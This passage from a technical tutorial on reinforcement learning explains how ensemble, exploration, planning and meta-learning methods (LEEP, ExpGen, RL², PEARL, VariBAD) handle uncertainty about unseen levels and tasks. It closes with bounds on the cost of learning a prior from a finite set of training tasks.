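4. At test time, act according to the combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{m(a|s)}{\sum_{b} m(b|s)}, \qquad \text{where } m(a|s) \text{ is the largest of } \pi_1(a|s), \dots, \pi_4(a|s)$$

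Suppose that three policies turn left at a junction with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while the fourth does the reverse. The highest probability for each direction is 0.9, so the combined policy turns left half the time. A simple average would turn left with probability 0.7. If all four policies turned left with probability 0.9, the combined policy would too. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum so that the combined policy would not give a low probability to an action that at least one member gives a high probability.

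The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are the same. At the junction with one dissenter, it is about 0.37 for every member.

The penalty discourages memorised routes. It applies to each policy only on that policy's own training levels, and another policy often won't have trained on the same level. If a policy follows a memorised route that nothing in the image explains, the others probably won't choose the same turns, and the penalty will be high. They may well make the same turn if the image shows a reason for it, such as a wall on the right that leads the policy to turn left.

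### The bound behind the method

The justification for LEEP is a lower bound on the return of a combined policy (Proposition 6.1). Let $\hat J_{\text{po}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a memoryless policy $\pi$ when each of $n$ environments $M_1, \dots, M_n$ is equally likely to be the true one. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward (or loss) in one step. For each policy $\pi_i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the average of $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)}$ over the states that $\pi_i$ visits in $M_i$. Then

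$$\hat J_{\text{po}}(\pi) \ge \frac{J_{M_1}(\pi_1) + \dots + J_{M_n}(\pi_n)}{n} - \frac{c}{n}\,(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n), \qquad c = \frac{r_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A single policy does well under uncertainty if the specialised policies do well in their own environments and the single policy can imitate all of them closely. The proof compares $\pi$ with each $\pi_i$ in $M_i$. Choosing differently in one state can reduce the return by at most an amount proportional to $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. The second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the policies can choose differently at every step. A standard inequality then converts the difference in action probabilities into a KL divergence.

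The bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the value that Cobbe and colleagues use, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is a million. The only reward in Maze is 10 for the cheese, so the $\Delta_i$ would have to average less than one millionth for the bound to exceed zero. Ghosh and colleagues say that they were not trying to find the tightest bound. By Proposition 6.2, maximising the right-hand side over all the policies together gives the best memoryless policy for the $n$ environments, but only if the weight on the penalty is large enough. With four policies and a reward of 10, this weight would be about 3.5 million, whereas the experiments used a weight of 1.

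Even an exact solution might not generalise. A policy that had memorised the best route through all 200 levels would be optimal in each of the four environments, and four copies of it would agree. LEEP seems to avoid this solution only because no member is trained on the levels missing from its set. The bound therefore motivates the method but doesn't explain why it works on new levels.

### Results on four games

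Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, Dodgeball and BigFish because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores in these games. They trained on 200 easy levels and repeated each run with five random seeds. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish the scores were similar, but LEEP's varied less between seeds. LEEP had a smaller gap between training and test scores than PPO in all four games.

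They also trained both methods on only 50 levels of Maze. PPO's score on new levels fell during training, despite its entropy bonus, and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP's score did not fall like this. A mouse moving at random sometimes finds the cheese, but the mouse trained with PPO may have kept running into the same wall.

Three comparisons in Maze and Heist show which parts of LEEP matter. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Replacing the maximum in LEEP with an average also made it worse. Distral, an older method for learning several tasks at once, has a similar structure but is designed to solve the training tasks faster. It learned the training levels faster but did not improve generalisation as LEEP did.

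LEEP's policies can act randomly where they disagree, but they have no memory, so they cannot follow the theory's recommended strategy of eliminating options that have already failed. After returning from a dead end, a mouse controlled by LEEP is as likely to enter it again as it was the first time.

### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced the random actions with deliberate exploration. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten ordinary memoryless PPO policies to collect reward and an eleventh policy, which has memory, to explore. The exploring policy's reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and the second most similar image from earlier in the episode, so it gets more reward for reaching places that look new. In Maze, it learns to visit every reachable cell and avoid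 the cheese, because reaching the cheese would end the episode.

In a new level, each of the ten policies selects an action. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where the ten agree again. The number is random because a fixed switching rule could trap the agent in a loop. For example, the explorer might move it one cell to the right, and the ensemble might then agree to move it back.

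With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. Ordinary PPO solved 56% and 24%, and LEEP solved 66% and 45% (both converted from scores out of 10).

The method works because exploration transfers well to new levels. Zisselman and colleagues measured the gap between training and test scores as a percentage of the training score. In Maze, the gap was 38.8% for the policy trained to maximise reward and 1.7% for the exploration policy, though a separate test of the exploration policy's settings gave 7.7%. In Jumper, a platform game, the gaps were 27.5% and 8.5%. The exploration policy had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja, including games where ExpGen brought no improvement.

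A likely reason is that a good search strategy is much the same in every maze. Keeping one hand on the wall works wherever the cheese is, while the best route depends on the maze. Zisselman and colleagues similarly argue that many different goals are possible in the same maze, and that the explorer's policy contains no information about any of them. They don't prove this, and they don't explain why the explorer also copes with new walls.

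Further tests in Maze separate the effects of the ensemble, randomness and memory. Replacing the explorer with random actions lowered the score from 8.2 to 6.2, slightly below LEEP's. An ensemble of four instead of ten still scored 8.0. PPO with memory but no explorer scored 5.4, no better than PPO without memory. As in the guessing game, memory helps little if training doesn't reward the agent for using it to search.

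Memory can even help an agent memorise its training levels. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It solved 85% of the training mazes, apparently by working out from its movements which maze it was in and then following a memorised route. In new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

Zisselman and colleagues also ran LEEP on all 16 games. Its average test score was higher than PPO's only in BigFish, Heist and Maze, although the differences were sometimes small. In many of the other games, LEEP did badly even on the training levels. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it scored 5.3 in training against PPO's 29.0. LEEP's four policies split the training steps between them, so each gets a quarter of the practice. After 50 million steps, LEEP beat PPO in Dodgeball by 4.6 to 3.7, in line with the original results. In Miner,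 a digging game, it still scored 0.8 against PPO's 8.8.

ExpGen is still not Bayes-optimal. It does not weigh the drawbacks of exploring against the value of what it might find out, and its ten policies can all choose the same wrong action. It also needs a different agreement threshold for each game. In Heist, eight of the ten policies must agree, but in five games the threshold is one, so the explorer never takes over. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration can be dangerous where one wrong action is disastrous. They suggest also checking whether the policies agree that an action is safe.

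### Handing over to a planner

An uncertain agent could also stop and plan. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) combined a PPO policy with a small language model. They trained PPO on 100 maps of FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes, and tested on other maps.

The agent measures its uncertainty by running the policy network several times with random parts switched off and comparing how much the action probabilities vary. Meanwhile, the language model proposes a route, and a simulation checks that the route is safe and reaches the goal. If the uncertainty is too high, the agent waits for a route, up to a time limit. Once a route passes the checks, the agent follows it even if the uncertainty is no longer too high.

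On a 6-by-6 map, the combined system had an average reward of 0.98, against 0.93 for PPO and 0.47 for the language model alone. When the ice was slippery, it scored 0.93, against 0.64 for PPO. On an 8-by-8 map, it scored 1.00, against 0.79 for PPO. On the slippery map, another method, SayCan, used the language model about as often but only for single steps, and scored 0.53. Gavenski and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from checking a whole plan and sticking to it.

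However, the planner uses simulation rules written by hand, so it starts with knowledge that PPO has to learn. An ordinary search algorithm with the same rules might also find safe routes on maps this small, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The method can't be applied to a game like Heist until someone writes or learns a model of how the game works.

### Other explanations of the gap

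The gap could also have causes largely unrelated to how the agent handles uncertainty, such as poor visual features. The network may respond to the background colour or other details that happen to correlate with success in the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks generalise better, which suggests that the quality of the network matters.

Another possible cause is the value function, the part of PPO that estimates the remaining return. The correct estimate may depend on details of a particular level, such as its length. If the policy shares a network with the value function, it may pick up these details too. Two methods from 2021, PPG and IDAAC, therefore train the policy and value function more separately. IDAAC also discourages features that reveal how far the agent is through an episode.

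The table gives the average scores Zisselman and colleagues report for new levels after training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The "Blind" column gives the scores Cobbe and colleagues' agent achieved without seeing the screen.

| Game | Blind | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
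| BigFish | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The pattern suggests that poor generalisation has different causes in different games. In BigFish and Plunder, a game about pirate ships, IDAAC helps a great deal and exploration helps little or not at all. Most of the improvement there must come from better features or a separate value function, but IDAAC changes both, so its results don't show which matters more. In Maze and Heist, IDAAC helps little or not at all. ExpGen trains its reward-seeking policies with ordinary PPO and the same kind of network as the PPO agent, yet switching to an explorer raises success in Heist from 24% to 74%. These policies evidently select good actions in some parts of a new level, and the agent's main problem is what to do in the rest.

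Ghosh and colleagues argue that better features cannot fully close the gap, because some uncertainty remains with any finite training set. That is true in principle, but the remaining uncertainty may be too small to matter. PPO agents without memory closed the gap when trained on 10,000 levels. This is expected under both explanations, because more levels improve the features and also leave fewer environments that fit the data.

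Weak exploration during training may also explain poor generalisation. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) describes a grid in which the agent always starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right. An agent that quickly learns to go straight across never learns what to do in the bottom left corner, and fails if a test starts there. More exploration in training would have prevented this, without any memory or search at test time. *Explore-Go* attributes part of the benefit of exploration to better features, because an agent that has seen more of the grid also learns to represent it better.

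This explanation is compatible with the epistemic POMDP, because broader practice gives the agent more data, which reduces its uncertainty. But it probably doesn't fully explain the Maze results. Zisselman and colleagues trained single policies on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the explorer's reward. The best did better than PPO on new mazes, but all of them did worse than ExpGen. Dodgeball remains hard whichever explanation is right. The best score in the comparison was 4.2 out of 19, from a method that trains on altered versions of the images.

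### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 200-level test, but often in versions that make their scores hard to compare. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains on a million recorded steps per game instead of live play. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers only BigFish, StarPilot and Miner. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the standard split, with 200 easy levels for training and unlimited others for testing. ExpGen with IDAAC had the best overall results in the 2023 ExpGen paper, but that comparison predates these methods.

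PPO may improve a great deal on its training levels yet do no better than random play on new ones. In the September 2026 preprint *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari trained PPO on eight of the games and compared it with an agent that chose its actions at random. After 25 million steps of Heist, PPO scored 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones, while the random agent scored 3.54 and 3.15. PPO's Heist score in the table above is also below that of the blind agent.

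Keshari also tested the same trained agents both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In Miner, after 8 million steps, sampling scored 5.93 on new levels, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 for random play. This looks like DQN's failure in the guessing game. Keshari suggests that the agent may be repeating a failed route, but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, where the screen keeps scrolling and the agent can't get stuck, always taking the most probable action scored higher, at 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling.

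Keshari's agents were weaker than those in most published work, partly because of limited computing resources, so their scores do not show how well PPO can do in general. Keshari also examined the code of 11 earlier projects that tested PPO or similar methods on new levels. All of them drew actions at random from the policy, nine without setting this explicitly in the test code. The agents behind published Procgen scores may therefore have had, by default, some of the randomness that a memoryless agent needs.

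## Searching a grid for a hidden goal

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to find out which task it is in. Zintgraf and colleagues use a small grid to show what a good search looks like and to test whether their agent, VariBAD (variational Bayes-Adaptive Deep RL), can learn to search that way.

The grid has 5 by 5 cells. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and one cell holds a goal that the agent cannot see. At each step, the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It earns 1 point for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 points for each step anywhere else. After 15 steps, the agent returns to the corner for the next episode, but the goal stays in the same cell and the agent keeps its memory. Each goal position is a separate task, and the goal is equally likely to be in any cell except those around the start.

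### Systematic search and posterior sampling

The goal can be in any of 21 cells, since the start and its three neighbours are excluded. An agent that knows the goal walks straight there and stays, which is the best any agent can do. If the goal is $d$ steps away, its return is $(16-d) - 0.1(d-1)$, which is 7.3 for the far corner and about 11.1 on average.

The Bayes-optimal agent starts by assigning probability 1/21 to each possible cell and rules out the cells it finds empty, as in the hall. In the first episode, the agent uses one step to leave the corner and can check a new cell on each of the other 14. It therefore finds the goal with probability 14/21, and its average return is 4.0.

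The agent should also choose carefully which seven cells to leave for later. If it leaves the ones along the bottom row and the right-hand column, it can walk along the bottom and up the right side in the second episode, reaching each of the seven by a shortest route. It then takes no extra steps because of not knowing which of them holds the goal. This is how the Bayes-optimal agent can match the informed one from the second episode onwards, as it does in the results of Zintgraf and colleagues.

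Posterior sampling is a common shortcut. The agent draws one possible goal from its belief, takes the shortest route there as if it were certain the goal was there, updates its belief and draws again. If it draws once per episode, it checks fewer than four new cells on average in the first episode, compared with 14 for systematic search. Later routes also cross cells it has already checked. In the grid, posterior sampling took six episodes to match the informed agent.

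Posterior sampling has a further weakness, which does not depend on the shape of the grid. Every action it takes is optimal for some task that the agent considers possible, so in the hall the agent would visit the cells in random order and never read the floor plan. Posterior sampling is attractive because planning for one sampled task only requires solving an ordinary MDP, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent has to plan over beliefs.

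VariBAD matched the informed agent from about the third episode, averaged over 20 training runs. Four runs produced exactly the Bayes-optimal search. The other 16 came very close, but the cells they left unsearched until the second episode did not all lie on one shortest route.

The grid has only 21 tasks, so an agent that trains for long enough meets all of them. The grid therefore tests whether an agent can find out which familiar task it is in, but not how it handles a new task, which was the difficulty in the guessing game and in Procgen.

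### Why telling the agent the task does not teach it to search

The simulator contains the goal position, so the researcher could give it to the agent during training. This is multi-task reinforcement learning, and it turns the problem back into an MDP. An agent with the goal position as an input soon learns to walk straight there. Looking into other cells would only lower its score, so it has no incentive to learn to search.

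The goal's position is not available at test time. If the agent uses its average estimate of the 21 possible positions instead, it will probably walk to a point near the middle of the grid and stay there. Even an exact belief about where the goal might be would not help a policy that has only acted with the position known. The policy has to train with the goal hidden to learn to search.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes task inference as an attempt to turn a meta-learning problem into an easier multi-task one. This works once the agent has identified the task. Until then, the agent needs a way to choose actions that will reveal the task efficiently, and the main designs differ in how they choose those actions.

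### RL²: leave it to the memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state and updates it at every step. The network's inputs are the current state, the last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of an episode. The reward is essential in the grid because the agent's position alone does not show whether it is on the goal.

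A trial consists of several episodes in the same task. The network's hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins. Training maximises the total discounted reward over the trial. The best action depends on the task, so the network can earn more reward if its hidden state records what earlier steps revealed, even though the training objective doesn't refer to a belief. In the grid, the hidden state would have to record which cells were empty and, once the agent had found the goal, where it was.

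The name refers to two kinds of learning. A standard algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks, and the trained network learns quickly within each new task by changing its hidden state.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with posterior sampling, which was given the true prior, on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2 and posterior sampling 138.1. Describing one of these MDPs takes 140 numbers, and 100 steps are too few to estimate them all, so it makes sense to use the actions that look better early on. RL² can learn to do this from training on trials of the same length. Over 100 episodes, posterior sampling was slightly ahead, at 1,939.5 against 1,913.7, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training RL² on long trials.

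RL² also trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes that it saw only through images, and tested it on 1,000 others. The agent from the best training run found the target in more than 99% of the new mazes. Its average successful route was 52.4 steps long in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again, and results varied greatly between training runs.

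### PEARL: act on one guess at a time

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, combine posterior sampling with a learned belief. Their method, PEARL, represents a task by a short list of numbers $z$, the task code. An encoder network turns each observed transition $x_i$ (a state, an action, the next state and the reward) into a Gaussian distribution over $z$, and PEARL multiplies these together:

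$$q(z|x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto \Psi(z|x_1) \times \dots \times \Psi(z|x_n)$$

The product is also Gaussian, and it becomes narrower with each factor. If three transitions each give a variance of 1, the product has a variance of 1/3. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the product. Rakelly and colleagues argue that this is right for a fully observed MDP, because a transition is equally good evidence about the task whenever it occurs.

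In a new task, the agent draws a code from the prior and keeps it for a whole episode. It then updates the distribution with what it observed and draws again. The policy's only inputs are the current state and the sampled code, so it has no information about how uncertain the agent is.

The consequence can be seen in tests with the half-cheetah, a simulated robot that must run either forwards or backwards without being told which. Zintgraf and colleagues found that VariBAD and RL² chose the right direction within the first episode. PEARL, which acted on its sampled code, could run the wrong way for the first two episodes. Across four sets of tasks with simulated robots, PEARL performed well only from about the third episode.

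PEARL's advantage is in training. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn from stored data that earlier versions of the policy collected. Rakelly and colleagues report that it needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than previous methods. Someone who can accept a couple of poor episodes in each new task may well prefer it.

### Using labels to train the belief

The researcher's knowledge of the task can be useful in training if the policy doesn't receive it directly. In *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) use it to train a separate belief network. This network learns to use the agent's experience to predict privileged information, which is available in training but not at test time. The policy then acts on the network's belief.

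In the grid, the label could be the goal cell. The network would give a probability to each of the 21 cells, and its loss would be $-\log b(c^*)$, where $b(c^*)$ is the probability it gave to the true goal $c^*$. Suppose the agent has found 14 cells empty. Over many training tasks with this history, the goal is in each of the seven remaining cells equally often, so the average loss is lowest when the network gives each of them 1/7, as Bayes' rule does. The policy never receives the label, so it still has to learn to search.

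Humplik and colleagues point out that researchers usually design the task distribution themselves and so have such information. When a full description of the task is missing, weaker information is enough, such as an expert's actions or a code for each training task. These require only that the researcher can tell the training tasks apart and return to them. A company with recordings from many buildings could not use this method if it did not know which building each recording came from.

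### VariBAD: learn the belief by predicting

VariBAD learns a belief without labels. It has three parts:

- **The encoder** is a recurrent network that processes the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution over a task code $m$, which has five numbers in the grid.
- **The decoder** takes a code drawn from this distribution and predicts what happens in the task, including at steps the agent has not yet reached.
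- **The policy** takes the current state and the belief, in the form of its means and standard deviations, and selects an action.

Let $\tau_{:t}$ be the experience up to step $t$ and $\tau$ the states and rewards of the whole trial. At each step, the encoder $q$ and the decoder $p$ are trained to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m|\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau|m)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(m|\tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m|\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

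The "evidence" is the logarithm of the whole trial's probability under the model, where that probability is an average over all possible codes. Computing this average is infeasible, but the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the program can estimate a lower bound from sampled codes.

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the trial. It is a sum over steps:

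$$\log p(\tau|m) = \log p_m(s_0) + \sum_{\text{steps}} \big[\log T_m(s'|s,a) + \log R_m(r|s,a,s')\big]$$

The parts are the log-probabilities that the decoder, given the code $m$, assigns to the starting state $s_0$, each next state $s'$ and each reward $r$. The decoder takes the actions as input rather than predicting them, because they come from the policy, not the task. In the grid, it predicts only rewards, since movement is the same in every task.

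The sum covers the future as well as the past, which is possible because training happens after the trial has ended, when the program has the complete record. Predicting the past would only require the code to contain what has already happened, but predicting the reward in a cell that the agent will visit later requires it to contain what earlier observations imply about that cell. After 14 empty cells, the best prediction for each remaining cell is again 1/7.

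The objective subtracts the KL divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step. The belief should therefore change only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. At the start of a trial, the previous belief is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code.

As a rough example, suppose the agent finds the goal and the standard deviation of all five numbers falls from 1 to 0.1, with no change in the means. The KL divergence is then $5 \times (\ln 10 + 0.005 - 0.5)$, or about 9.0. If the decoder previously gave the goal cell a reward probability of 1/7, certainty would raise the log-probability of its prediction by $\ln 7$, about 1.95, for each step on the goal. Five such steps outweigh the penalty. Zintgraf and colleagues observed that the standard deviations fell almost to zero once the agent found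 the goal.

The full objective is the policy's expected return plus a weighted ELBO at every step. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder only to predict and the policy only to maximise return. They found it unnecessary to train the encoder for return too, and leaving this out made training much faster. The agent doesn't use the decoder at test time, but researchers can use it to inspect the belief. In the grid, the decoder's predicted reward fell to zero for each cell the agent had found empty.

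Without the decoder and the ELBO, VariBAD would be much like RL². The two performed similarly in the grid during the four episodes they were trained for, though none of the 20 RL² runs was exactly Bayes-optimal. RL² got worse in the fifth and sixth episodes, while VariBAD did not. Zintgraf and colleagues think that RL²'s 128-dimensional hidden state became unstable, whereas VariBAD's belief had settled on one task and stayed there.

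### What the designs assume about training tasks

| Design | What the policy receives besides the state | What training needs besides a supply of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Its own memory | Nothing |
| PEARL | One task code drawn from the belief | Stored experience, sorted by task |
| Privileged task inference | A belief trained on labels | A label for each training task |
| VariBAD | The mean and width of the belief | Nothing |

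All of them rely on the agent learning the right prior from the tasks it is given. Ideally, the researcher can draw a fresh task for every trial without running out. A program that generates random MDPs allows this, and so does the grid, where repeated draws soon cover every possible task. When the tasks are real buildings or patients, the supply is limited.

Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish algorithms that keep drawing new tasks during training from those that draw $N$ tasks once and reuse them. PEARL trains in the second way, since it keeps a separate store of experience for each training task.

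A small fixed set of training tasks can teach the agent a wrong prior. Suppose only five of the 21 cells held the goal during training. The policy with the highest training return would check those five by the quickest route and might never look in the other 16. Labels would not correct this, because a belief network trained on the same tasks would learn to give the other 16 cells zero probability. VariBAD's decoder would likewise learn to predict no reward there. Better inference therefore cannot make up for missing tasks. How many tasks an agent needs is a separate question, which later work studied with a goal hidden on a half-circle.

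### Does an explicit belief help?

RL² trains a policy with memory only to maximise return, which *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) calls implicit task inference. In explicit task inference, as in PEARL and VariBAD, a separate model estimates the task and passes the result to a memoryless policy. Both can in principle be Bayes-optimal, because the history contains everything needed to compute the belief, and theoretical work shows that training a memory to maximise return tends towards Bayes-optimality. The practical question is which is easier to train.

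Early results favoured explicit beliefs. In Zintgraf and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD and did worse on the half-cheetah. Ni and colleagues suspected that poor implementation explained many such results. They tuned a plain recurrent policy and tested it on environments from papers on six specialised methods, including meta-reinforcement learning tasks and tasks with hidden velocities or delayed rewards. The recurrent policy was at least comparable to the specialised method in 18 of the 21 environments.

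The recurrent policy had mixed results against VariBAD. It did better on the half-cheetah and, compared with a later off-policy version of VariBAD, on two simpler tasks, Semi-Circle and Wind. It did worse when a simulated ant or humanoid had to find out which direction to run. Ni and colleagues point out that their off-policy algorithms also did worse on the ant and humanoid when the agent could see the task. The training algorithm, rather than the way of inferring the task, may therefore explain those two losses. For the same reason, the wins do not prove that implicit inference is better.

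Some of the tuned details made a large difference. Many earlier programs used one recurrent network for both the policy and the value function. A shared network failed to learn in two simple environments where separate networks succeeded. Lengthening the history used in training from 64 to 400 steps also raised the return from −85.2 to −74.6 in a task where the half-cheetah had to find out how fast to run.

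*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison, between RL² and a version with the same layer sizes plus decoders that predict the next observation and reward, much as in VariBAD. The tasks were small enough to compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. On most of them, including simple bandits and a cart that has to find a hidden goal on a track, both agents came close to the optimal return.

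Only the agent with the decoders did so on two harder tasks. One was a version of the Tiger problem, in which the agent has to choose between a door with a treasure (10 points) and a door with a tiger (−100). It loses 1 point each time it listens for the tiger, but what it hears is often wrong, and the tiger may change places in the meantime.

The other task was a bandit with 11 arms. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. If all ten are equally likely to be good, trying them in turn takes 4.5 wrong pulls on average, which loses 18 points compared with knowing the good arm from the start. Pulling the oracle once loses about 4.5. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the answer consistently. An agent with exact posterior sampling would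 never pull the oracle, because it is not the best arm in any of the ten possible tasks.

To examine what the agents had stored, Kuo and colleagues also trained networks to translate each agent's internal state into the exact Bayesian belief and back. Translating the state into the belief can succeed even for an untrained recurrent network, which may keep a redundant record of the history. Translating the belief back into the state is a stricter test, because it fails if the state differs between histories that lead to the same belief. The agent with decoders did better on this test than RL², even where their returns were equal.

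That difference could matter when conditions change. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving tiger task with hearing that was right 70% of the time, then tested them at 80% without further training. The agent with decoders averaged −15.9, and RL² averaged −25.6.

This is the best evidence so far for explicit beliefs, but the RL² agent in the comparison used one recurrent network for both the policy and the value function, an arrangement that had failed in tests by Ni and colleagues. Those tests used different training algorithms, so the problem may not apply here. Still, a tuned RL² with separate networks might have done better on the two hard tasks.

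Explicit beliefs are also easier for people to inspect, and *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits VariBAD with this advantage over RL². But recent systems often do without explicit beliefs. In *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use recorded data to train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to infer hidden features of the task, such as an unobserved force on a robot, from a short stretch of recent history. A search procedure then uses the transformer's predictions to choose a sequence of actions. The system matched or beat strong offline methods on simulated robots. This shows that an agent can plan under uncertainty about the task without a separate belief, though it doesn't isolate the effect of implicit inference, because the system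 adds planning as well as memory. Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of memory-based learners from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trains on a far larger range of tasks.

On current evidence, a well-tuned memory is enough for many tasks in which the agent comes across the relevant information while pursuing reward. An explicit belief seems most useful when the agent must first give up reward to get information, as with the oracle arm, and is rewarded for using it only later. Return alone is then a weak signal for training the network what to remember, whereas a decoder trains it at every step.

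## A goal on a half-circle and the number of training tasks needed

An agent that trains on too few tasks can learn a wrong prior. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, ask how many training tasks an agent needs to do almost as well as a Bayes-optimal agent on new tasks from the same distribution.

The main example is a point robot that moves on a plane and must find a hidden goal on a half-circle of radius $R$. The goal is at $(R\cos\theta, R\sin\theta)$, so the angle $\theta$ defines the task. Every angle between 0 and $\pi$ is equally likely. The Bayes-optimal robot goes to the half-circle, moves along it until it reaches the goal and stays there. In later episodes it goes straight to the goal. A robot trained on $n$ sampled angles could learn the same search, but its training data contain no direct evidence that goals can also lie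 between those angles.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Rimon and colleagues first estimate the prior from the training tasks, then look for the policy that would be Bayes-optimal if the estimate were correct. Their Lemma 3 bounds how much worse this policy can do because of errors in the estimate.

They work with costs, which the agent tries to keep low, instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and $C_{\max}$, and the agent acts for $T$ steps in total. Let $L_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ in task $\theta$, and let $L_f(\pi)$ be its average when the density $f$ is the prior:

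$$L_f(\pi) = \int L_\theta(\pi)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Let $\hat f$ be the estimated prior, $\pi_{\text{BO}}$ the best policy for $f$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat f$. The lemma bounds the regret of $\hat\pi$:

$$L_f(\hat\pi) - L_f(\pi_{\text{BO}}) \le 2\, C_{\max}\, T\, \|f - \hat f\|_1, \qquad \|f - \hat f\|_1 = \int |f(\theta) - \hat f(\theta)|\, d\theta$$

The integral on the right is the L1 error. It is 0 when the two priors are the same and 2 when they do not overlap. Half of it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for the same event.

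The proof has three steps:

1. Take any policy $\pi$. Its cost in a given task does not depend on the prior, which only determines how much weight each task gets. Since the total cost in a task is at most $C_{\max}T$, changing the prior from $f$ to $\hat f$ changes the policy's average cost by at most $A = C_{\max}\, T\, \|f - \hat f\|_1$.
2. The policy $\hat\pi$ is the best one for $\hat f$, so $L_{\hat f}(\hat\pi) \le L_{\hat f}(\pi_{\text{BO}})$.
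3. Applying step 1 to both policies and step 2 in between gives

$$L_f(\hat\pi) \le L_{\hat f}(\hat\pi) + A \le L_{\hat f}(\pi_{\text{BO}}) + A \le L_f(\pi_{\text{BO}}) + 2A$$

The factor 2 appears because the proof uses step 1 twice. Applying the same reasoning to the difference between the two policies' costs, which is also at most $C_{\max}T$, could avoid it.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the delivery robot in the hall with four cells estimates the probabilities as 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, when the true value of each is 0.25. The L1 error is 0.1. With a penalty of 1 per minute and a limit of 4 minutes, the lemma bounds the loss at 0.8 minutes. But the robot would read the floor plan first under either prior, so the actual loss is zero.

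### Estimating the prior from a sample

The training sample itself is a very poor estimate of a continuous prior. It gives each sampled angle a probability of $1/n$ and every other angle zero, so its L1 error is 2 however large $n$ is. Rimon and colleagues therefore smooth it by kernel density estimation (KDE). They place a small bell curve on each sampled angle $\theta_i$ and average the curves:

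$$\hat f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n h \sqrt{2\pi}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{(\theta - \theta_i)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

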